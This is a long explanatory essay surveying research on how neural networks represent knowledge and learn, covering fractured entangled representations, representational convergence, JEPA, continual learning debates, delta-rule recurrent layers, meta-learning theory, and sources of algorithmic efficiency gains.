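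Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. Fractured means that separate mechanisms handle what is really one regularity. Entangled means that things that should be independent affect each other. A simple case of fracture is the V-shaped function |x|, which a network could compute in either of these ways:

k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

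With k, a and b all equal to 1, the two formulas agree everywhere. Changing k makes the whole V steeper or flatter, but changing a affects only the right side. The second formula is symmetric only because a and b happen to be equal.

The hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, and that large models may have them too. Kumar and colleagues describe three possible problems. A principle learned separately in several contexts may not carry over to one with little data, so generalisation suffers. Inventing a new face is harder for a system that doesn't represent faces as symmetrical. And if a model does arithmetic one way in calculus and another way in physics, learning a better method in one doesn't improve the other.

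"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" argues that the order of discovery matters most. In the ancestry of Picbreeder's skull image, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent instead trained a network to match the finished picture from the start. A language model similarly trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. Gradient descent may not be the cause, because Woolley and Stanley found in 2011 that Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when given fixed pictures to match.

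### From a small picture to a large model

The weight sweep favours the evolved network, because Picbreeder produced offspring by changing weights and people kept the ones they liked. A network whose altered copies still looked interesting therefore had more descendants. The trained network was optimised only to match pixels. The two networks also differ in objective, search method and order of discovery, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

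The wiring differs in practice too. The layered version has room for many connections that the evolved network doesn't use, and gradient descent used them. When Kumar and colleagues restricted gradient descent to the raw evolved wiring, it failed to reproduce the picture. They were more successful in answering another objection, that the trained network might have tidy features spread over combinations of units. They still found disorder when they examined such combinations and when they changed weights in random directions.

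The biggest gap is scale. In the podcast episode *Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem* from The Jim Rutt Show, co-author Kenneth Stanley concedes that these networks have dozens to hundreds of connections while language models have billions, and that nobody has a good general measure of fracture and entanglement. He would still bet that large models have the problem. Some critics suggest that the tangle may be good in some way we don't understand. He replies that modular design has clear advantages in engineering and evolution.

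The evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. A 2025 image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures fit the hypothesis, but a shortage of examples could also explain them. Kumar and colleagues also argue that a model can stop making such mistakes while its internal representations remain fractured. The skull shows that this is possible, but it means that success on tests cannot count against the hypothesis.

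*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Stanley co-wrote, describes mixed evidence from newer models. Researchers have found regular geometric arrangements inside language models for counting, colours and days of the week. But GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% when the prompts changed in form but not in meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in fragments.

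Stanley also asked on the podcast why models that did so well in mathematics competitions had produced so little new mathematics. That argument is much weaker now that models have solved the hundreds of open problems Aaronson described. Any disorder inside these models has not prevented original results, although it might mean that those results take more resources to produce. Gan and Isola also found many small random changes to large pretrained networks that improved performance, so useful variations are easier to find near those networks than near the trained skull.

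### Better organisation from the same kind of search

Training by gradient descent can also keep a representation well organised. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares a recurrent network whose connections were all trained with one whose internal connections stayed random while only its input and output connections were trained.

The task required two networks to accumulate evidence about hidden quantities. Both networks represented the quantities separately after one observation, but only the fully trained one still did so after the last.

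In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) turned the weight sweep into a score. They changed each nonzero weight slightly, used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object, and calculated the share of weights that passed. They also repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, in one case reducing a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The surviving units were more symmetrical, and the networks scored above zero, while networks cut to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. Scores peaked at a particular depth for each picture and rose with better optimisers.

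One weakness of the score is that a weight that does nothing also passes. The theory behind it is also shaky. Do and colleagues argue that well-organised solutions become a vanishing share of all solutions as networks get wider, but their formula implies this only for networks with at least three layers. Still, the experiments suggest that wiring and depth affect which solution gradient descent finds, even when the network can represent both.

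Sheppard and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed the loss. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to squeeze the main network's activations or attention weights through a bottleneck of a few numbers and reconstruct them. The main network then minimised

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network has a reason to produce them. The autoencoder learns only from the values it already reconstructs best, which stops it from adapting to the irregular ones.

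On a Picbreeder butterfly, this made the hidden units visibly more regular, though not from every random starting point. The researchers then tried it on division modulo 97, which has only 9,312 possible problems. A small transformer trained on half of them soon memorises those answers but takes far longer to learn to solve the other half, a delay known as grokking. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, shortens the delay. The table gives the median number of steps to 99% accuracy on the unseen half.

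| What the autoencoder compresses | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One unit's activations across problems | 48,000 | Only 1 run in 8 succeeded |
| A layer's activations on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 |

The best version was 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, though two of its eight runs without weight decay failed. Each step also takes more computation because there are two networks to train. In one version, an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the number of steps from 98,000 to 33,000, so part of the gain comes from compression rather than from anything the autoencoder learned about regularity.

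Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the claimed harm to further learning. They built a network by hand to compute |x| symmetrically and trained others of the same size to compute it. They then trained each network on only the right half of the V-shaped graph, changing the target to a flatter slope and back, and measured the error on the left half after 20 rounds. The hand-built network forgot much less, as long as the slope changed in small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit the symmetry, the hand-built network lost its advantage.

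The evolved skull, butterfly and apple networks also forgot less than trained ones. They forgot more when the researchers gave them spare units, and every network forgot badly when it had to learn an X painted on one side of the skull. In another test, the researchers initially trained new networks with an extra loss term that made the distances between their activations match those in an evolved network. These networks forgot less than ordinary trained networks, which is good evidence that the organisation itself matters.

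But these tests mainly detect entanglement. In the formula with separate weights a and b, training on the right half changes only a and leaves the left half unchanged, so a fractured network with no entanglement would pass perfectly.

### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable models are becoming more alike because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. If training instead gave each network its own arbitrary representations, different networks should have little in common.

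Their measure compares neighbours. For each item i, such as a photograph, they find the k items whose vectors are closest to it in one model and the k closest in the other. With N₁(i) and N₂(i) as the two sets,

similarity = average over i of (number of items in both N₁(i) and N₂(i)) / k

If k is 10 and the two models share three neighbours on average, the similarity is 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model their captions, then measure how often pictures that are neighbours have captions that are neighbours.

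Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, and those that were more similar did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and because larger models are more likely to be able to reach a good shared solution. The similarity between language and vision models was still low, at about 0.16 out of 1.

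*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later narrowed the claim by showing that wider or deeper networks can score as more similar merely because of their size. The paper corrects for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those items no longer matched.

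*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original measure compares nearest neighbours and ignores distances. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 100. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that models converge in how items relate to each other but not in exact geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that performance and similarity are linked only under the neighbour measure.

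Even strong convergence would not rule out fracture, because the convergence measure shows which inputs a model treats as similar, while a weight sweep tests how the model's parts depend on each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same distinction in causal terms, noting that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still behave differently after an intervention. For instance, the two formulas for |x| give the same output for every input until someone changes a weight.

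### Training a network to recombine what it knows

An older version of this debate concerned language. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this argument by training recurrent networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice", but with the word "jump" appearing only on its own. The networks failed almost every time on new commands that combined "jump" with other words.

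In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters but changed how it was trained. Each training episode had its own invented language, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating or reordering. The network received some worked examples and had to translate new phrases. Because the meanings changed between episodes, memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn how to combine whatever meanings the examples implied.

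On a new language, 25 people translated 80.7% of the phrases correctly and the network translated 82.4%. The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the network's training. On established tests of using familiar words in new combinations, the network's error rate was below 1%, while the rate for the same architecture with ordinary training was at least seven times as high. But the network failed completely on new sentence structures and on outputs longer than those it had practised, because it had learned only the kinds of recombination that its training episodes rewarded.

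Mondorf and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method to combinations of geometric transformations. Their transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, beat much larger language models of the time on new combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that special episodes aren't always necessary. Ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations when they had enough data and parameters and the training tasks covered the range of possible tasks well enough.

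### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that the prediction target is the problem. A video of a street contains a car whose path is fairly predictable and leaves whose movements are not. A model that must predict every pixel spends much of its effort on the leaves, and the best it can do there is a blurry average. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the missing part:

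loss = ‖ predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder(hidden part) ‖²

Because the model also learns the encoder, it can leave out details it cannot predict. It could also give every input the same representation, which would reduce the loss to zero. To counter this, researchers can compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder or add a loss term that keeps the representations spread out.

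Assran and colleagues (2023) compared image networks trained to predict different targets. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using 1% of the ImageNet labels. Accuracy was 66.9% when the network had learned to predict representations and 40.7% when the same kind of network had learned to predict pixels, even though the pixel-predicting network had trained for longer. Pixel prediction does better when researchers can retrain the whole network on labelled images, which suggests that the network contains much of the useful information but a simple classifier has more trouble using it.

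Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was trained on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. It took 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates video. LeWorldModel (2026), a much smaller system that LeCun co-developed, learns directly from pixels with only two loss terms, one for prediction and one to prevent collapse.

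The case for predicting representations instead of raw data is weaker for language. Words already leave out most of the detail that makes pixels hard to predict, and language models trained on tokens have kept improving. Predicting representations may still help when added to token prediction. LLM-JEPA (2025) kept the usual token loss, added a term for predicting the representation of one version of a text from another, such as code from its description, and improved results after fine-tuning. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which transformers that also predicted their own next internal state learned more compact representations.

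### Expressive power or training?

For the skull, the evolved network is itself one setting of the layered architecture's weights, so the architecture could express the better solution, but gradient descent didn't find it. Lake and Baroni's transformer and Assran and colleagues' image model also suggest that the limit was training rather than expressive power, because each improved under different training with the same architecture.

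In all these cases the optimiser was still a form of gradient descent. The improvements came from changing the objective, through an extra loss term, a different target or a different set of tasks. A loss that rewards only correct outputs gives the same score to any two networks that produce them, so it cannot be relied on to select the better organised one. A more exact optimiser would not fix that by itself, although Do and colleagues' results suggest that a better one can help once the wiring is right.

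The diagnosis is less certain for large language models, because nobody has a well-organised network with the same abilities to compare them with. Researchers therefore can't tell how much of a model's apparent disorder would go away with better training, or how much more the model could then do.

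## Learning during use, and where the two parts merge

All the training described so far ends before anyone uses the model. After a company releases a language model, the weights normally stay the same until the company trains a new version. Continual learning means continuing to learn during use without losing earlier abilities. People do this all their lives, and several researchers think present AI systems can't because they lack the right learning algorithm.

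### Sutton and Javed's argument

Sutton makes this case with his former student Khurram Javed in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview about Oak Lab, the company they founded to build agents that learn from their own experience. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any learner in it, if only because it contains other learners. For example, two equally large systems could not hold complete models of each other. A learner's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the learner is in, so its knowledge has to change when its situation changes.

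Sutton and Javed don't think simulated training data can solve this, because people have to build the simulation and judge whether it is right. One interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and that he wants the agent to make those corrections itself.

The alternative is to keep training a model after its release. Javed calls the obstacle to this "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole network on one new example damages what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, which makes programming software, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its autocomplete model on a large batch. That doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific, because they have only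 a single stream of examples.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things, a separate problem called loss of plasticity. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart, then another two, through thousands of pairs. Accuracy on new pairs fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th pair, roughly the level of a linear classifier. Sutton explains that ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide. The remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary gradient descent that also keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. It kept the networks learning without a change in architecture, so the problem was in the learning algorithm. However, the experiments used small networks and artificial sequences of tasks.

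Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size and have the system learn those step sizes, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new random units and test them through training. Javed says developers could not add this to an existing language model, because the system has to be learning how to learn from the beginning. Sutton and Javed hope to make it work in the next couple of years.

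Sutton also overstates what is missing when he says no system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it, since V-JEPA 2 did so with robot arms. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done this with a model built on abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

### How much data people need

Language models also need far more data than people. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Olmo Hybrid trained on about six trillion tokens, roughly 60,000 times as many. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists this gap among the puzzles that remain even if scale explains most of AI's progress.

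The comparison isn't quite fair, because a child also sees, hears and handles things and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while the model learns about more subjects than any one person does. Even if these differences accounted for a factor of 100, a factor of 600 would remain.

Better training can recover some of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues tested how well a model could perform with a fixed 200 million tokens of training data and unlimited computation. With standard recipes, repeating the data or enlarging the model eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was 30 times stronger than usual, and averaging several separately trained models helped further. They estimated that their best combination would, in the limit, match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. That is a larger reduction than the factor of about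 1.8 from Olmo Hybrid's change of architecture. Both are far below 60,000, and they aren't directly comparable because Kim and colleagues allowed themselves unlimited computation.

### Byrnes on imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain, has argued for years that general intelligence needs an algorithm that keeps learning as it thinks. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), he proposed that a transformer's activations can adapt quickly to a new text, but only a few steps beyond the concepts in its training data. He had very low confidence in the post, and in 2023 he added a warning not to assume he still agreed with it.

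In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes described the brain as running such an algorithm. A person working on a problem may need what they learned in the first half to think through the second half. Byrnes expected people to write AGI's learning algorithm themselves instead of finding it by automated search. Automated search suits very complicated programs that take little compute to run, such as image classifiers, but learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and take a lot of compute to run.

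Byrnes makes a narrower argument in his more recent post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). He distinguishes keeping track of new information from learning new concepts and building further concepts on them. His examples of the second are a game-playing system that improves over a million games against itself and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. He says that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

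Suppose researchers train a transformer to predict the next move of a deep Q-network as the network learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To keep improving as the Q-network would, the transformer has to reproduce with its activations alone what the Q-network does by changing its weights. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning algorithm, but a transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it can compute in one pass. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to know where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out.

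A transformer that writes enough steps could also represent a learning algorithm, so the argument isn't strictly about expressive power. Byrnes accepts that possibility but considers it irrelevant in practice. He also says his argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or can't reach superintelligence. He expects that someone will eventually write an algorithm that lets a system learn continually by changing its weights, and that it won't look like a longer context or a better set of notes.

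### Learning from the context

A language model can learn something new without changing its weights, by using examples or explanations in its input to get better at a task. This is called in-context learning, and GPT-3 made it widely known in 2020. Researchers disagree about how far it can go.

In a thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, you first have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication. For each token it produces, the model starts again at the first layer with the same weights and has to work through that chain of ideas in a fixed number of layers.

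One commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* replied that the model carries over the keys and values its layers computed for earlier tokens, and that these affect later tokens much as changed weights would. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to itself, and its early layers can then turn that explanation into a usable concept. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that help. Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more textbook material, which it must again make sense of in one pass. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

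Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, so he relied on indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which makes sense if models are good at using concepts from that data and poor at forming new ones. He thinks models can do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything during them. A person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do the same.

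He also noted that mathematicians had not seen models invent useful new conceptual frameworks. Models have since solved open problems, which weakens that evidence, though a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

### What released systems do instead

*Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes how companies work around frozen weights. They give models long contexts, in some cases up to two million tokens, and let them search the web or a database of notes from earlier conversations. They can also train a small LoRA adapter on new material, or mix old data with new to limit forgetting. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up such systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

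Notes help only if the model can distinguish relevant notes from irrelevant ones. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, treated notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant, while Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple. It predicts that both memory and the use of long contexts will keep improving in 2026 and 2027. Those improvements would let models keep track of more, but Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether they would also let models build new concepts on top of one another.

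Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, but the late-2026 experiments in which models change weights directly are modest. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them without any training. The model was given its weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming workspace, and it could test each edit before submitting it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the main set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Continual learning requires gains to build on one another, and these didn't because every session started from the original weights.

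In another experiment that The Rio Times describes, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Because such a small change produced such a large gain, the edit probably brought out abilities that the small model already had, as with the model that improved after training just 13 parameters.

Even if continual learning needs a new algorithm, it may not need a very different kind of system. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that a new paradigm for AGI would very likely still use neural networks, and probably deep learning. Sutton and Javed's proposal keeps gradient descent and adds to it.

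### A layer that learns while it reads

In some architectures, learning from the context follows a rule that one can write down exactly. Suppose a recurrent layer keeps a matrix S as its state, and should return the value v when it receives the key k. It returns Sk, so half its squared error is

ℓ(S) = ½‖v − Sk‖²

Raising the entry in row i and column j of S by a small amount raises the i-th output by k_j times that amount. The slope for that entry is therefore −(v_i − (Sk)_i)·k_j, and the slopes for all the entries together form the matrix −(v − Sk)kᵀ. Gradient descent with step size β subtracts β times this matrix:

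S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which multiplies out to S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers use the same update, except that they also fade old contents and use a different scaling. If k has length 1, each update multiplies the error by 1 − β, so β = 1 removes the error and β = 2 reverses its sign, which lets the layer swap two variables.

Rescorla and Wagner proposed the same delta rule for animal learning, where k marks the cues present and S holds their strengths.

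Linear attention uses the simpler update S ← S + vkᵀ. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes this too as one step of gradient descent, but on a different loss, −v·(Sk). This loss is lower when the output, Sk, points in the same direction as v. Its gradient, −vkᵀ, doesn't depend on S, so the layer adds vkᵀ whether or not it already returns the right value.

To see the difference, suppose each value is a single number, so that S is a row of two numbers, and the keys are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. With a step size of 1, the layer has to store 2 under a, replace it with 5, and then store 8 under b.

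| After | Delta rule | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 2 under a | S = (2, 0) | S = (2, 0) |
| Storing 5 under a | S = (5, 0) | S = (7, 0) |
| Storing 8 under b | S = (8, 4) | S = (11.8, 6.4) |
| Final answer for a (should be 5) | 8 | 11.8 |
| Final answer for b (should be 8) | 8 | 12.2 |

At the second step, the error is 5 − 2 = 3, and the delta rule adds only that, while linear attention adds 5 to the 2 already there. At the third step, the state (5, 0) returns 0.6 × 5 = 3 for b, so the error is 5 and the delta rule adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

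The last update gives the right answer for b but makes the answer for a wrong, because the two keys overlap. This is catastrophic forgetting with only two adjustable numbers. The state could have held both facts, since (5, 6.25) returns 5 for a and 8 for b, so the failure is one of learning. Alternating between the two pairs would fix it, since each further round reduces the error on a to 36% of its previous value, but the layer processes a text only once.

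S is part of the model's representation, because it holds what the model has taken from the text. The layer is also a learning algorithm, because it uses each new token to update S. Ordinary training adjusts a second set of weights, which stay frozen during use and compute the keys, the values and, in many designs, the step size from each token. Training can therefore reduce forgetting by giving unrelated facts keys at right angles to each other.

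*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) trains a network on sequences of tasks so that it learns its own update rule. The training objective includes performance on earlier tasks, to discourage forgetting. The learned rule beat hand-designed ones on Split-MNIST, in which a network learns handwritten digits two at a time, without keeping examples of earlier digits. A later version of the paper also discusses the method's limitations compared with the best methods that start from a pretrained model.

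### Nested Learning

Behrouz and colleagues extend this idea to the whole system. They argue that architectures and optimisers are both memories that compress a stream of data, but differ in which data they compress and how often they change. A layer like the one above stores information about tokens, while an optimiser stores information about gradients.

Gradient descent with momentum is their simplest example of this. Instead of moving the weights W by the latest gradient g alone, it keeps a running total m:

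m ← m + ηg, then W ← W − m

The first step adds each new gradient g to m, just as linear attention adds each new association to S. (In practice, older gradients usually fade from m.) Like the linear attention update, this is one step of gradient descent, on a loss that is lower when m points in the same direction as g. Training a linear attention layer with momentum therefore involves several nested learning processes. The state S learns from the tokens, m learns from the gradients, and the weights that stay frozen during use learn from m.

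Behrouz and colleagues arrange such learners in levels according to how often they update. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes. During use, its attention responds to every token, while the small networks between the attention layers, which hold much of its long-term knowledge, never change. The researchers compare the transformer to a person with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. They propose adding parts that update at intermediate rates, so that some parts can adapt quickly while slower ones preserve what matters.

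They also point out that the parts affect each other. The architecture produces the gradients the optimiser uses, so the best optimiser may depend on the architecture. The same transformer can also reach a very different solution when trained with a different optimiser.

Their test model, HOPE, combines a layer that learns how to modify itself with memories that update at different rates. According to Transformer, it outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it has at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the idea wasn't new and probably only makes the model forget a little less. He also noted that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas a human-level learner would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was facing. Behrouz himself doubted that his results were enough.

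Updating a state by the delta rule is gradient descent, whether or not HOPE succeeds. But that alone is no reason to think the extra levels will learn new concepts as well as pretraining does.

### Any learning procedure from one gradient step

Another theorem makes it even harder to keep the two parts separate. Meta-learning means learning how to learn from a range of tasks. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) does this by choosing only the initial weights θ. It chooses them so that one or a few ordinary gradient steps on a small dataset D produce a network that does well on new cases of the same task. With one step, the network's answer to a new input x\* is

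f(x\*; θ − α × slope of the loss on D at θ)

*Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) proves that MAML with a deep enough network is as flexible as a recurrent network that reads the dataset and can process it in any way, even though MAML's update rule is always plain gradient descent. With suitable initial weights, a single gradient step can approximate any function that takes one training example (x, y) and a new input x\* and returns an answer. With several training examples, it can approximate any such function that ignores their order.

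Depth matters because one gradient step on one example can change a weight matrix only by a single column times a single row. Several matrices in sequence combine these changes into a much richer one. Finn and Levine set the initial weights so that the error signal carries the label y backwards through the network while the activations carry x and x\* forwards. The final layers combine all three. This works with squared error and the usual classification loss, but it would not work with absolute error, because the slope then depends only on whether the prediction was too high or too low, and the rest of the information in the label is lost.

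The theorem creates a problem for the experiment that holds one part fixed and varies the other. A researcher who keeps gradient descent and changes only the initial weights could, in principle, obtain any procedure for learning from a few examples. A recurrent network whose weights never change can also carry out any such procedure. A change that seems to affect only what the network contains may therefore change how it learns.

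Like other universality theorems, this one doesn't show that training will find the right weights. In Finn and Levine's experiments, MAML's initial weights could go through many more gradient steps than they had been trained for without overfitting tiny datasets. On tasks unlike those in training, MAML also did better than networks that read the whole dataset as input. So building in gradient descent helped the system generalise, even though both approaches could represent the same procedures.

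### Learning rules that machines discover

DiscoRL goes further by learning the update rule. Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2025. In standard reinforcement learning, people define what the agent predicts, such as future reward, and write the rules for updating it. A DiscoRL agent chooses actions and also produces lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network takes these outputs and the rewards as input and produces targets for the outputs. The agent takes gradient steps towards those targets. An outer process adjusts the second network so that agents that learn from its targets earn more reward.

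The rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it.

This counts against Byrnes's 2021 argument that automated search is a poor way to design learning algorithms. In 2026, he still wrote that even the ambitious searches cover a space of only about 100 bits, but DiscoRL adjusts a whole neural network. However, people designed much of the system, including the agent's architecture, the use of gradient descent and the idea of learning from targets. The discovered rule also works by changing the agent's weights over millions of steps, so it doesn't contradict his claim that frozen weights can't imitate such a process.

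### Whether the question survives

The question of which part is the bottleneck still makes sense if one says which learner it is about.

| Learner | Representation | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The architecture's weights | Gradient descent on the training loss |
| Reading a text | The state S, or the stored keys and values | The update rule built into the layers and tuned by training |
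| DiscoRL's outer process | The weights of the network that sets the targets | Gradient descent on how well the agents learn |

Replacing linear attention with the delta rule counts as a change of architecture in ordinary training, but for the learner that reads the text, it changes only the learning rule and leaves the state the same size. So when a hybrid with delta-rule layers needs less training data, its advantage over other designs could come from a better way of learning from each text. That would fit Li and Merrill's finding that Olmo Hybrid was better at remembering which attribute belonged to whom.

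Sutton and Javed want the weights to keep learning after release. Byrnes argues that in-context learning cannot replace this, and his critics think it might. Researchers could help settle the disagreement by running his linear algebra experiment in two ways, once with the textbooks in the context and once with the same textbooks as training data. If the model mastered the subject only in the second case, in-context learning would be the bottleneck. If it failed in both, changing the weights by today's methods would not be enough either, as Sutton and Javed expect.

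Even if a failure occurred only in the context, the cause could be either a state that was too limited or an update rule that was too weak. In the example with two keys, the rule caused the failure, because a state of two numbers could have held both facts. With a third key and an unrelated value, generally no state of two numbers could return all three values, so a better rule would not help.

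## What past progress implies for forecasts

Language models now need far less computation to reach a given level of performance than they did in 2012. Working out which inventions reduced it is the closest the field's history comes to changing either a learner's representations or its learning algorithm while holding the other fixed. It also matters to forecasters, who often assume that efficiency will keep improving at its past rate.

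In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by rebuilding old methods and testing them against new ones. They measured progress by compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only C/f operations to match what an old method achieves with C, its gain is f.

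### Many small gains and a large one

They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising each layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

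AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

Testing a model's parts one at a time can exaggerate how much each contributed, because the gains don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues returned four components of their modern transformer to something like their 2017 versions, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

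The large gain came from replacing the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all with AdamW, and fitted a curve to the best loss each type reached with C operations:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove.

| Architecture | A | α |
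|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The transformer's higher α means that its loss falls faster as computation grows. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to that of the 2017-style transformer gives the computation each needs for the same performance:

C_LSTM / C_transformer = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C_transformer^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

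The last exponent is about 0.33, so the transformer's advantage grows roughly tenfold for every thousandfold increase in computation. The formula gives an advantage of about 14 at 10^16 operations and about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10^22, the scale the researchers use for 2023. They report 1,309 at that scale.

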